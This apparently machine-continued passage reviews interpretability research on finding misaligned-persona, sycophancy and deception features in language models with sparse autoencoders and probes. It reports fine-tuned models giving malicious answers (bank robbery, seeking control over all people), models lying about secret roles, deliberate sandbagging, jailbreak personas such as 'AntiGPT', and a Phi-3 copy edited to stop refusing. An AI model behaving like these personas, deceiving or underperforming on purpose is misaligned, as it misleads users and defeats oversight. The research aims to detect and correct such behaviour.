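Concepts that need more than one dimension, such as the circle of weekdays, could upset this ordering. A dictionary can keep lowering its loss by dividing a circle into ever shorter arcs, with a feature for each, and spend features on a common concept that could have gone to rare ones. In the model that Michaud and colleagues use, concept frequencies fall with rank $i$ as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a single concept falls with the number of features $n$ assigned to it as $n^{-\beta}$. When $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of distinct concepts found grows only as

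$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, values within the range they consider, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as wide finds only about five times as many concepts. In one simulation where only the most common concept could absorb extra features in this way, a dictionary of 100 million features found 3 million concepts.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries have this problem. When they let a concept's strength vary as well as its position on the circle, which they consider more realistic, extra features stopped helping at about two per dimension. If real dictionaries do have the problem, auditors would need even wider ones for rare concepts than the frequency rule suggests.

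### Limits of the rule

Templeton and colleagues tested the rule on one layer of one model, using concepts that a single word can name. Even for these concepts, searching for the word causes errors, since "lead" usually doesn't mean the metal. Deception and flattery are even harder to count. A courtier can praise an emperor at length without using a word like "flattery", so a word count can't measure how often sycophancy occurs.

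The dictionaries' training text closely resembled Sonnet's own, so it is also unclear whether a concept's frequency matters in the dictionary's text or in the model's. The chess commenter's advice to train on plenty of text about the concept could replace extra width if the dictionary's text matters, but it may not help if the model's text does.

A concept without its own feature may still appear in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A search for a single New York City feature would miss this combination.

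Evidence from image models suggests that frequency matters outside Sonnet too, but gives less support to the idea that wider dictionaries are always better. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) looked for features that match labelled properties of photographs. For one rare property, birds with purple underparts, none of the four images retrieved through the matched feature showed it. In one type of autoencoder, features matched the labels best at a width of 512 and less well beyond that, while in another the match kept improving up to 2,048.

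### OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2 and GPT-4

OpenAI published its own experiments on dictionary width in June 2024, shortly after the Sonnet study. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of many sizes on GPT-2 small and on a series of models that included GPT-4. The largest had 16 million features, and they trained it on 40 billion tokens, using activations from GPT-4's residual stream five sixths of the way through the model.

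Only 7% of its features were dead. Gao and colleagues attribute this to two changes in training. They initialized the encoder weights as a copy of the decoder's, and they added a loss term that trained dead features to reconstruct what the others had missed. About 15 million features were alive, more than in Anthropic's dictionary of twice the width.

On GPT-2 small, they also checked whether wider dictionaries recover concepts that people would expect to find. They assembled 61 classification tasks, on subjects such as sentiment and the language of a text, and found the single feature that did best on each. Wider dictionaries generally scored better. As the number of features active at once increased, scores first rose and then fell.

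Gao and colleagues warn against judging width by reconstruction error, because a wider dictionary can reconstruct activations more easily. An infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its own feature, but researchers would learn nothing from those features about how the model organises concepts.

Even 16 million features left out a lot. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* suggests that a full map of a leading model may need billions or trillions of features. Templeton and colleagues thought their Sonnet dictionaries were also probably orders of magnitude too small, and that finding every feature with their methods would take much more compute than training Sonnet did.

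### Safety features by dictionary

The safety-relevant features cited in the Sonnet study come from its smallest and largest dictionaries. The table gives examples by topic.

| Topic | Cited from the 1-million dictionary | Cited from the 34-million dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Code and hacking | Unsafe code, code errors, phishing | Backdoors |
| Flattery | Sycophantic praise | Sarcastic praise, "me too" empathy |
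| Deception | Secrecy, betrayal, seeming harmless while being dangerous | Treacherous turns, biding time, tricking people, lying about one's actions |
| Power | Plots to take over the world, political revolution | Desire to seize power, world domination |
| Dangerous AI | AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity | Self-improving AI, AI that disregards human values |
| Weapons | Biological weapons, uranium enrichment | Biological weapons, engineered viruses, smallpox, nerve agents |
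| Crime | Making weapons or drugs, planning terrorist attacks | Making drugs, bomb-making, scam emails |
| Surveillance | Spying on someone, gathering information in secret | None |

The study does not show that the features in the last column need a very wide dictionary. The main text cites a biological weapons feature from the largest dictionary, but the appendix also lists one from the smallest. The appendix has eight entries from the largest dictionary on biological weapons and dangerous pathogens, including separate ones for smallpox and for engineered viruses. This looks more like feature splitting than a new concept appearing, although nobody has published a stitching test on these features.

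The appendix cites no safety features from the 4-million dictionary. A biological weapons feature is very unlikely to have been present at 1 million, absent at 4 million and present again at 34 million. More likely, the team picked examples from the dictionaries it was searching. That would also explain why every surveillance example comes from the smallest dictionary.

A fair test would run the same labelled examples through all three dictionaries and compare the best features. It would also have to correct for luck, because the best of 34 million candidates tends to look better than the best of 1 million even if neither dictionary has learned the concept. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* corrects for this by subtracting the score of an untrained dictionary of the same width.

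The choice of dictionary can also change the result of an experiment on the same model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* examined which features changed when a model was trained further, and classified some of the changes as collateral. When the model was trained to use software tools, the collateral share in a deep layer was 42.5% with a dictionary of 16,000 features, 26% with 65,000 and 12% with 262,000.

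Comparisons between large and small models have the same problem. Sonnet's largest dictionary has about 45 times as many alive features as a public dictionary of 262,000 features could have, and its smallest has about four times as many. If the treacherous turn feature appears only in dictionaries with millions of alive features, a dictionary of 262,000 would probably miss it even in Sonnet, so failing to find it in a small model with a dictionary of that size would be weak evidence that the model lacks it.

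## Misaligned-persona, sycophancy and deception features found in small open models

Several groups have searched small open models for safety-relevant features, and most found features that fit the description. Their function is harder to determine. A feature that distinguishes lies from true statements may contribute to lying, respond to the topic of lying, or pick up an accidental difference in wording between two sets of text. The most thorough comparison between a production model and small ones concerns misaligned-persona features, which OpenAI found in GPT-4o and other researchers then looked for in open models.

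### Persona features in GPT-4o

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that wrong answers in other subjects can have the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

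To see what had changed inside the model, the team trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on the residual stream halfway through GPT-4o. They used the version that had not yet become an assistant, and 136 billion tokens of its pretraining text. They then ran 44 test questions through the assistant before and after the harmful fine-tuning and computed, for each feature $i$,

$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

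where $\bar f_i$ is the feature's average strength over the tokens of the test conversations. They averaged this change over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 features that had risen most.

A feature's activation can rise without affecting the model's behavior, so the team steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features. For the 40 that caused the most misalignment, they tried 15 strengths and chose the highest that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. They kept ten features, most of them about sarcasm, satire or fiction.

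The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers named "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat logs it responds to jailbreaks, especially those that tell the model to play a character without scruples. Its peak strength is higher on a random jailbreak of that kind than on a random ordinary request 96% of the time, and higher than on a random jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time. When the researchers raised the feature in GPT-4o and gave it a prompt offering one wish, the response was a request for unlimited control over the lives of all people. Lowering the feature in the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

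Wang and colleagues also tested why training on bad advice would strengthen a persona. They steered the original model toward the toxic persona and measured how well it predicted the training answers. Its predictions improved on every set of bad advice and got worse on almost every set of good advice. Strengthening the persona is therefore a quick way for training to reduce loss, but it also strengthens the persona's other behaviors. The persona feature also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

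Wang and colleagues call this a relatively straightforward audit. They knew the misbehaviour in advance, could elicit it easily, and could compare the model with its version from before a short fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) show that the difference in activations between two such versions on the first few tokens of random text is enough to reveal the subject of a narrow fine-tuning. An auditor looking for deception in a finished model usually lacks these advantages.

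### Counterparts in Llama and Qwen

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, describe a similar project that they stopped when they learned of OpenAI's. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad medical advice to make them misaligned. Their dictionaries had 131,072 features, one sixteenth as many as OpenAI's, and were trained on less than a two-hundredth as many tokens. About 70% of the training text came from The Pile, about 30% from chat logs, and 0.5% from the kind of harmful examples that cause emergent misalignment.

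They also ranked the features differently. Let $\delta$ be the change in the average activation at the last token before the model's reply. The score of feature $i$ is the cosine of the angle between this change and the feature's direction:

$$s_i = \frac{d_i \cdot \delta}{\lVert d_i \rVert\, \lVert \delta \rVert}$$

A high score means the model's activity moved in the feature's direction, which can happen even if the feature stays below its threshold. Arditi and Chen picked ten features from the 200 highest-scoring in one layer of each model. They read the strongest examples, had Claude rate each feature's relevance, and measured how steering changed the answers to 32 multiple-choice questions, such as whether to return a lost wallet.

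Several of the chosen features closely resemble those in GPT-4o. One in Llama responds to jailbreaks that ask for an evil character, and another to "AntiGPT", a persona that does the opposite of what the assistant would. Qwen has features for sarcasm and for fictional villains such as Sauron. When the evil-character feature was raised, Llama, given one wish, asked for a cyberattack and a nuclear disaster that would kill millions. Setting all ten features to zero in one layer clearly reduced the misaligned models' misaligned answers but did not eliminate them. Arditi and Chen did not report removing ten random features for comparison, so part of that drop might come from disturbing the model.

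The features depended little on the random seed used for fine-tuning. When Arditi and Chen repeated the fine-tuning with three seeds, all ten Llama features were among the top 200 every time. In Qwen, five of the ten were in the top 200 every time, and nine were at least twice.

The match with GPT-4o was weaker partly because many of the features also became more active, though to a lesser degree, after fine-tuning on *good* medical advice. This surprised Arditi and Chen, who tentatively suggested that assistant training may suppress these features so strongly that any further training weakens the suppression.

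The dictionaries also differ in their training text. In a preliminary test on one layer of Llama, a dictionary trained only on pretraining text had substantially fewer relevant features than dictionaries trained on data that included chat logs. OpenAI's dictionary had such features without chat data, but it was 16 times as wide. The frequency rule would explain both results, because requests to play an evil chatbot are probably much more common in chat logs than on the web.

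### Four open models with a random control

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison, using the same Llama and Qwen models with Arditi and Chen's dictionaries and adding Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B with dictionaries released by Google. Gemma 3 27B is too large to count as a small model, so it is a useful comparison. The team fine-tuned each model on harmful medical, legal or security advice and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on good advice in the same subject, to cancel out changes that any training in that subject would cause.

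The researchers read the automatic labels of the features that had changed most, chose roughly 30 features per model and steered with each. To measure misalignment rates, they had GPT-4o-mini grade 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions. They counted only steering settings that left at most 10% of the answers incoherent.

| Model | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
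|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |

The fine-tuning column gives the highest rate across the three subjects. The paper's summary lists lower figures for Llama and Qwen than its results by subject do.

Three of the four effective Llama features, and one of Qwen's, were already on Arditi and Chen's lists, although the two groups ranked features differently. Gemma 3's strongest feature responds to attempts to turn the assistant into an uncensored or evil version of itself, and Vetter and colleagues consider it similar to GPT-4o's toxic persona.

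They also steered each of the three small models with 50 random features from the same lists of features that had risen most. The highest rate each random feature reached averaged 0.2% in Qwen and 0.06% in the other two. The chosen features averaged 3.3% in Qwen, 2.2% in Llama and 4.6% in Gemma 2. Most of the chosen features therefore did little, but the few strong effects were not caused by steering in general. How much a feature had risen did not predict how well it steered the model.

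The steering rates in the table increase with model size, but I think this is weak evidence that persona features get stronger as models grow. The comparison covers four models from three families, studied with dictionaries from different makers, and the largest model also had the widest dictionary. Fine-tuning made the three small models misaligned at almost the same rate, so they seem to have had about the same capacity for misalignment. There were also only eight questions. Qwen's 16.3% could come from just two of them, while Gemma 3's 62.1% requires at least five. These rates can't be compared with GPT-4o's because OpenAI used more questions and a stricter grader.

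In Gemma 2, lowering a feature for megalomaniacal declarations cut the misalignment rate to about 1%, but lowering the feature that most strongly caused misalignment did not reliably reverse it. The same was true of Qwen's strongest feature. In GPT-4o, by contrast, all ten of OpenAI's features could both cause misalignment and reduce it. So a feature that can make a small model misbehave is not always the one that fine-tuning relied on.

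Raising some features that had fallen during the harmful fine-tuning greatly reduced misalignment. After medical fine-tuning, raising a Llama feature for statements about being an assistant cut misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%, and raising a Qwen feature for safety warnings cut it from 20.7% to 2.5%. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* likewise reports that several features that had fallen during training could re-align the company's misaligned models.

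All these studies chose features by examining a model that was already misaligned, so the features might reflect the misalignment rather than cause it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting persona directions before any misaligned model exists and testing them against matched random directions. The steering results in open models already rule out the simplest version of this concern, because Vetter and colleagues caused misalignment by amplifying features in models that had not been trained on the harmful advice.

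### Sycophancy and refusal in Phi-3 Mini

Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, is about half the size of Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers who searched it for refusal and sycophancy started from directions that were known to change its behaviour, and asked whether a few dictionary features could rebuild them. They trained dictionaries on text in the form of instructions and replies, at layers from 8 to 28. For a given direction $v$, a fitting procedure looked for a small set $S$ of features, with weights $a_i$, such that

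$$v \approx \sum_{i \in S} a_i\, d_i$$

The refusal direction came from a public copy of Phi-3 Mini whose weights someone had edited to stop it refusing. Two features were enough to rebuild the direction. One activates most strongly on obscene text and the other on apologies. Removing the rebuilt direction from the model reduced refusals at least as reliably as removing the original, and did not lower the model's score on a general knowledge exam. The researchers also found the same two features by comparing average feature strengths on harmful and harmless prompts. The test used only 100 prompts and one automated judge, and the researchers doubted that the result was robust. Still, because removing the rebuilt direction reduced refusals, the two features appear to take part in refusing and not just to recognise harmful requests.

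The search for sycophancy features was less successful. The sycophancy direction was the difference between the model's activations on flattering and non-flattering answers to multiple-choice questions. The model normally disagreed that everyone should eat candy for every meal, but when steered with this direction it agreed and called the idea sound dietary practice. Three features reconstructed the direction poorly. They seemed to respond to answers that were sometimes wrong, to repeated phrases, and to the point in a multiple-choice question just after the answer. When steered with the reconstruction, the model gave a confused answer, saying it agreed that candy for every meal was *not* a good idea. In two Gemma models, the researchers found no small set of features that reproduced the effect of the sycophancy direction.

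Choosing the answer option that most activates one of the three features gives 56.1% accuracy on the general knowledge exam, compared with 68.8% for Phi-3 Mini itself. The researchers called the feature "truthful", but the result did not carry over to another test of truthfulness.

The steering result suggests that Phi-3 Mini probably does represent agreeing with the user. The dictionary may lack a feature for it, or the examples may have been unsuitable for finding one. The direction was built from multiple-choice answers, so it contains a lot of information about multiple-choice answers, and the features mostly captured that.

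A search for a sycophancy feature in Llama-3.1-8B compared exam questions with and without an added sentence claiming that three other AIs had agreed on a wrong answer. One feature was about ten times as strong with the sentence as without it, but it also responded to logical and mathematical notation. Even ignoring that, the comparison only shows that the feature responds to the pressure. Under the same pressure, a sycophancy feature would have to differ between cases where the model gives in and cases where it doesn't.

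### A deception dictionary for SmolLM2

SmolLM2-135M has 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as Llama-3.1-8B. Caleb DeLeeuw's *SmolLM2-135M Deception Behavioral SAEs* describes 54 dictionaries for it. DeLeeuw gave the model the same prompt many times, with some randomness in how it chose its words, so that some replies were honest and some deceptive. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled them. Because the prompts are identical, any difference in activity has to come from the replies, which avoids one of the problems above.

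This produced 181 usable replies, 96 of them deceptive. A probe on the raw activations classified about 69% of them correctly in layer 4, its best layer, after adjusting for the unequal group sizes. The best probe on dictionary features reached 67.2% in layer 21, where the raw activations gave 52.9%. With 181 replies, chance alone moves such a figure by about four percentage points, so the 69% is unlikely to be luck. The 67.2% is more doubtful because it is the best of 54 attempts and each dictionary had 2,304 features, more than twelve for every labelled reply.

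The labels are a bigger problem than the noise. Six of the nine prompts gave the model a reason to hide information, for example about an accounting error. The other three assigned it the role of a werewolf, a fascist or a member of the mafia. For these, a reply counted as honest if the model stayed in its role and as deceptive if it drifted out of it. DeLeeuw acknowledges that this measures consistency in role-play and advises against using the dictionaries as a deception detector.

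Many replies were also hard to understand. Labelling timed out on two of the role-play prompts, and DeLeeuw suspects the replies were too incoherent to classify. Because the signal peaks early, 13% of the way through the model, he also thinks the probe may be reading surface patterns in the tokens. That seems the best explanation to me. A model that struggles to tell a consistent story gives us few examples of lying to learn from, whatever features its dictionary contains.

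DeLeeuw later tested whether such dictionaries can change behaviour (*V4 Sandbagging SAEs*, 2026). He told SmolLM2, TinyLlama and a one-billion-parameter Llama to answer trivia questions wrongly on purpose, then intervened through the dictionaries. The interventions changed how often the models answered correctly, but dictionaries with shuffled labels or reversed directions changed it by the same amount, to within 0.15 percentage points, in all nine combinations of model and layer. He concluded that the interventions merely disturbed the models.

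In the same Llama model, removing five attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, restored 13.7 percentage points of accuracy, far more than removing five random ones. Only about half of that gain was specific to the instruction to answer wrongly. The model therefore had parts that affected the behaviour but that the dictionary missed, so a failed dictionary intervention is not reliable evidence about the model itself.

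### True and false statements in DistilGPT-2

DistilGPT-2 is smaller still, with 82 million parameters. Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, tried to remove deception from it altogether. GPT-4 wrote 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements, and Kapelko trained dictionaries on the activity of two MLP layers as the model read them. Each feature received a deception score:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{\max f_i \text{ on false statements}}{\text{mean } f_i \text{ on true statements} + \epsilon}$$

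where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Kapelko removed up to 50 of the highest-scoring features, fine-tuned the model on the false statements alone, and repeated the cycle ten times.

Each removal made the deception score fall sharply, and each round of fine-tuning raised it again, often above its starting level. Meanwhile, the model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko concluded that deception is spread through the model and entangled with its general abilities.

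The experiment doesn't support this conclusion well, mainly because its score divides a maximum by an average, which favours features that are rarely active. Suppose a feature has strength 10 on 1% of the statements in both sets. It cannot distinguish true from false, yet it scores $10/0.1 = 100$. A feature with strength 2 on every false statement and 1 on every true one distinguishes them perfectly but scores only 2. The features that Kapelko removed may therefore have had little to do with falsehood. He also did not remove random features for comparison, which he names as a limitation, so the damage to the model's predictions may have nothing to do with deception.

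There is also no evidence that DistilGPT-2 represented which statements were false. *Rift* (2026) controls for this by comparing a model that has learned the correct answers but lies when it sees a trigger with one simply trained to give the same wrong answers. DistilGPT-2 went through several rounds of training on false statements, so it is closer to the second model. Its features could reflect the topics or phrasing of GPT-4's two lists, so the results can be explained without a concept of lying.

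When Kapelko kept blocking the same features, without searching again after each round of fine-tuning, perplexity jumped to 120 after the first round. He took this to mean that even brief fine-tuning had made the old dictionary invalid. The persona studies successfully applied dictionaries trained on the original models to fine-tuned ones, perhaps because they fine-tuned larger models more gently. An auditor who uses the original model's dictionary on a modified model should check that it still reconstructs the activations well.

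### A shared label and a shared role

Some features in very small models have labels related to deception. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionaries, lists a feature in the second layer of GPT-2 small that two language models independently described as responding to words about dishonesty and deceit. For a feature in a later layer, one language model described it as responding to words for deceitful behaviour, and the other to repeated uses of the word "outright". Both descriptions could come from the same passages, since people often write of "outright lies". Neither label is evidence of what GPT-2 small does when it produces a false statement.

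Feature labels can mislead in large open models too. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B play a game in which one player has a secret role and benefits from hiding it. The model regularly lied about its role, and it kept lying when the researchers set features with labels such as "tactical deception and misdirection methods" to their minimum or maximum. They suggest that the labels may be wrong or that the dictionary may not capture what drives the lying. Llama 3.3 70B has nearly nine times as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B, so small model size is not the only reason a feature's label may not match its role.

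Researchers can also search for features by their effect on behaviour rather than by their labels. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) counted a reply as honest if the model revealed a secret key and as deceptive if it did not. It classified 112 features as deception features because steering them could flip the outcome. This method gets closer to behaviour, but its criterion is very broad. A reply counts as deceptive even if the model politely declines to reveal the key or steering has reduced its output to nonsense. Some of the 112 may be features for refusing or for following instructions.

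OpenAI's work on GPT-4o includes a better example of a deception feature with a measured effect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating at programming tasks and again compared feature activity before and after. They found a feature that is most active on conversations in which one character lies to another, which suggests that it concerns the topic of deception. Raising it also made GPT-4o more likely to answer confidently when a question required tools it didn't have, and only one other feature they tested had a larger effect on this behaviour. They report only the effect of raising the feature, so it is still unknown whether the model's ordinary false claims depend on it.

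Researchers have repeated most of the persona-feature work in small models. The same kind of fine-tuning raised similar features, raising those features directly produced similar behaviour, and attempts to reverse it partly succeeded. The searches for deception features in SmolLM2 and DistilGPT-2 did not establish as much. To test for a counterpart of GPT-4o's deception feature, researchers would need a small model that makes coherent false claims about its tools. They would then have to raise and lower the candidate feature and compare the effects with those of random features. The 7-to-9-billion-parameter models in the persona studies are more promising for this test than a 135-million-parameter model.

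## Deception and safety probes measured across model sizes

The searches for deception features in SmolLM2 and DistilGPT-2 could not show whether a feature was missing from the model or only from the autoencoder's dictionary. Probes avoid this problem because they don't need a dictionary, so researchers can run the same labelled examples through models of many sizes and compare how well a probe performs on each.

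In most of these comparisons, probes work better on larger models. Their accuracy on the smallest models matters more for a claim that small models lack a feature, since even a probe that is right only 65% of the time has detected some signal.

### Arguments for right and wrong answers

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) told models to argue for either a right or a wrong answer to multiple-choice exam questions on subjects such as business ethics, nutrition and US foreign policy. They counted arguments for wrong answers as deceptive and tested whether a linear probe could distinguish them from arguments for right answers, using the activations at the last token. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and two DeepSeek versions, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that had further training in step-by-step reasoning.

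The paper's abstract reports that probe accuracy was at chance for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 70–80% for models above 7 billion, and over 90% for the larger models' reasoning counterparts. Accuracy peaked about two thirds of the way through the layers. But a figure caption in the same paper says only that accuracy stayed under 70% for models below 3 billion parameters, which could still be well above chance. The abstract suggests that the smallest model has no readable difference between the two kinds of argument, while the caption allows for a weak one.

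The small models were also worse at following the instruction to deceive. Boxo and colleagues classified 66.5% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses as deceptive, against 79.2% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Suppose these are shares of the arguments that were meant to be deceptive, all the other arguments were honest, and equal numbers were meant to be deceptive and honest. A perfect detector of actual deception would then agree with the labels on about 83% of the small model's arguments and 90% of the large one's. This would account for a gap of about six points, much less than the reported one. The researchers also had another model screen out arguments that ignored the instructions, which should shrink the effect further.

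The bigger problem is probably that small models may not know the right answers. The label depends on which answer the argument defends, not on which answer the model would have given. If a model does not know the right answer, its activations may be much the same whichever side it argues, so a probe would have nothing to detect. The trend could therefore partly reflect differences in exam knowledge. Size is also not the only factor, since the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored about ten points higher than the ordinary model of the same size. Boxo and colleagues doubt that writing a wrong argument on request is true deception.

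### Removing one direction after another

A successful probe gives one direction that separates the examples, but there may be others. To count them, Boxo and colleagues used a repeated-removal test called iterative nullspace projection. If the probe has weights $w$, the test replaces each activation $x$ with

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

This removes the activation's component along $w$, so the old probe gives the same output on every example. The researchers then trained a new probe on what remained, removed its direction too, and repeated this until new probes did no better than chance. This took about 20 rounds for the 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 for Qwen's 14-billion-parameter and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter models.

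Larger models have more directions to remove, so a higher count does not by itself show that they have more ways of representing deception. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) lists a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions for Qwen2.5-3B and 5,120 for the 14-billion-parameter model. The stream is 2.5 times as wide while the count is five times as high, so width explains only part of the increase.

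The method may inflate the rest. If the first probe's direction is at an angle $\theta$ to the true one, deleting it leaves a fraction $\sin\theta$ of the signal, which is 87% at 60 degrees. With a fixed number of examples, a probe tends to estimate the direction less precisely in a wider stream, so a wide model could need dozens of rounds of deletion even if it had only one deception direction. Probes on the larger models also started from a higher accuracy, so they had further to fall. The count measures how hard the signal is to erase and may greatly overstate the number of distinct directions.

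Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, applied the same method to Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. In a game where the model lies about itself, such as by claiming to be human, removing one deception direction lowered the AUROC in a deep layer only slightly, from 0.84 to 0.82. An auditor who does this to a model of this size should therefore expect much of the signal to remain.

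### Twenty base models and a fitted law

Wu and Wei measured the effect of size much more thoroughly. They trained probes on 20 base models, meaning models that have not yet been trained as assistants, from five families and with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They built six datasets, each with up to a million labelled examples. None is about deception as such, but two come close:

- In the truth task, a statement such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is paired with the same statement about the Marine Corps.
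- In the sycophancy task, a user makes a claim and the assistant agrees. The probe has to tell whether the claim was false.

Three more tasks concern harmful requests, either on their own, inside a jailbreak, or hidden in material that an AI agent reads. The sixth is to judge whether a piece of content breaks a given rule. Within each pair, the examples differ only in the words that decide the label. This matters because word counts alone gave an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00 on 14 public safety datasets, so a probe could do well on those using vocabulary alone.

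With the error defined as $E = 1 - \text{AUROC}$, the results at a million labels follow a power law in the number of parameters $N$, counted in billions:

$$E(N) = A N^{-\alpha}$$

For the truth task on Qwen2.5, $A$ is about 0.15 and $\alpha$ about 0.22, so each doubling of size cuts the error by 14%. The measured AUROC rises from 0.82 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.94 at 72 billion. This increase confirms the direction of the trend in "Caught in the Act", but there is no size below which the signal vanishes.

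A second formula describes what happens with fewer labels. For $D$ labels,

$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5 - E(N)\bigr)\,\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

where $B$ is about 3,400 for truth on Qwen2.5. The error starts at 0.5, which is guessing, and falls towards $E(N)$ as labels accumulate. Because $D$ is multiplied by $\sqrt{N}$, it falls sooner in larger models. With 400 labels, the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.55 for the 1.5-billion model and 0.63 for the 14-billion one. With a million, it gives 0.87 and 0.92. The same small model can look almost empty or quite readable, depending on how many examples the researcher has collected.

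The next table shows how many labels a probe reading every layer at every token needed to reach an AUROC of 0.80 on each Qwen2.5 model. The figures come from the measured curves.

| Parameters | Truth | Sycophancy | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 310,000 | 5,200 | 600 |
| 1.5 billion | 11,000 | 1,700 | 210 |
| 3 billion | 3,100 | 810 | 110 |
| 7 billion | 6,200 | 870 | 96 |
| 14 billion | 2,100 | 710 | 69 |
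| 32 billion | 4,700 | 520 | 34 |
| 72 billion | 480 | 280 | 32 or fewer |

Even the smallest model reached the target on all three tasks, though on the truth task it needed about 650 times as many labels as the largest model.

Wu and Wei also tested a simpler probe that reads only the last token at one layer, much like the one in "Caught in the Act". On the truth task, it needed about 395 labels to get halfway from chance to its best performance on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only 65 on the 14-billion-parameter one. Too few examples is therefore a plausible reason why the earlier study's smallest model scored near chance, though the tasks differ, so this is not proof. Large sets of labels also help with deception. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes for falsehoods were still improving on a test of sabotage by AI agents when the training set reached 153,000 rows.

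*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that lie detectors tended to improve with model size, especially in Llama models, but scored above 0.98 on every model tested. Scores this high leave little room to show a trend with size, and they give no evidence that the small models lack a concept of deception.

The choice of layer can also exaggerate the trend. For the simpler probe, reading the last layer instead of the best one raised the error by 0.084 on the 0.5-billion-parameter model but by only 0.018 on the 72-billion-parameter one. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network made almost no difference on this task, changing the AUROC by an average of −0.001 across 13 base models.

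### Size, training or knowledge

The error fell with model size in all 30 combinations of task and family, but sometimes only slightly. For the rule-breaking task, $\alpha$ was 0.04 in the Gemma 4 family. At that rate, a model ten times as large would have 9% less error. The largest $\alpha$ for the same kind of probe was 0.63. Wu and Wei suspect that noisy labels explain why the law fits the rule-breaking task less well than the others.

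Comparing one small model with one larger one is a poor basis for a claim about size, even within one family, because it can give the wrong answer. When Wu and Wei fitted the truth law to neighbouring pairs of Qwen2.5 models, the larger model had the higher error in one of the six pairs. The fitted slope stabilised only once the largest model compared had about ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

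Boxo and colleagues thought the width of the residual stream was a key reason for their probes' success. That would fit the idea of superposition, in which a narrow stream has to pack its concepts more tightly. The larger study can't separate the effect of width from that of parameter count, because the two rise together. When Wu and Wei predicted the error of a model they had left out, their predictions of the error's logarithm were typically off by 0.219 when they measured size by width, 0.216 by parameter count, and 0.295 by number of layers.

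Training also affects the error a good deal among models of the same size. Wu and Wei ran the truth task on copies of OLMo-3 that its developers released from different points in training. In the 7-billion model, the error fell from 0.286 early in training to 0.111 in the finished base model. It was 0.105 at the end of the second training stage, about the same as the 0.103 of the 32-billion model at the end of its first. Training OLMo-3 as an assistant lowered the error again, to 0.096 at 7 billion parameters. Newer model families can also reach a similar error with fewer parameters. The fitted line for Qwen3.5 gives an error of about 0.055 at 9 billion parameters, close to the 0.056 measured for Qwen2.5 at 72 billion.

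Training adds knowledge, among other things. The truth task uses facts from Wikidata, an online database, and many of them are obscure. A model that never learned where Bruce Darnell served can't represent which of the two statements is true, even if it has a good concept of truth. The sycophancy task was meant to avoid this problem by keeping only facts that a 0.5-billion Qwen model judged correctly in both the true and the false version. About 72,000 of the 576,000 pairs in the truth dataset passed, or one in eight. Random answers would pass one in four, so passing is not good evidence that the model knew the fact.

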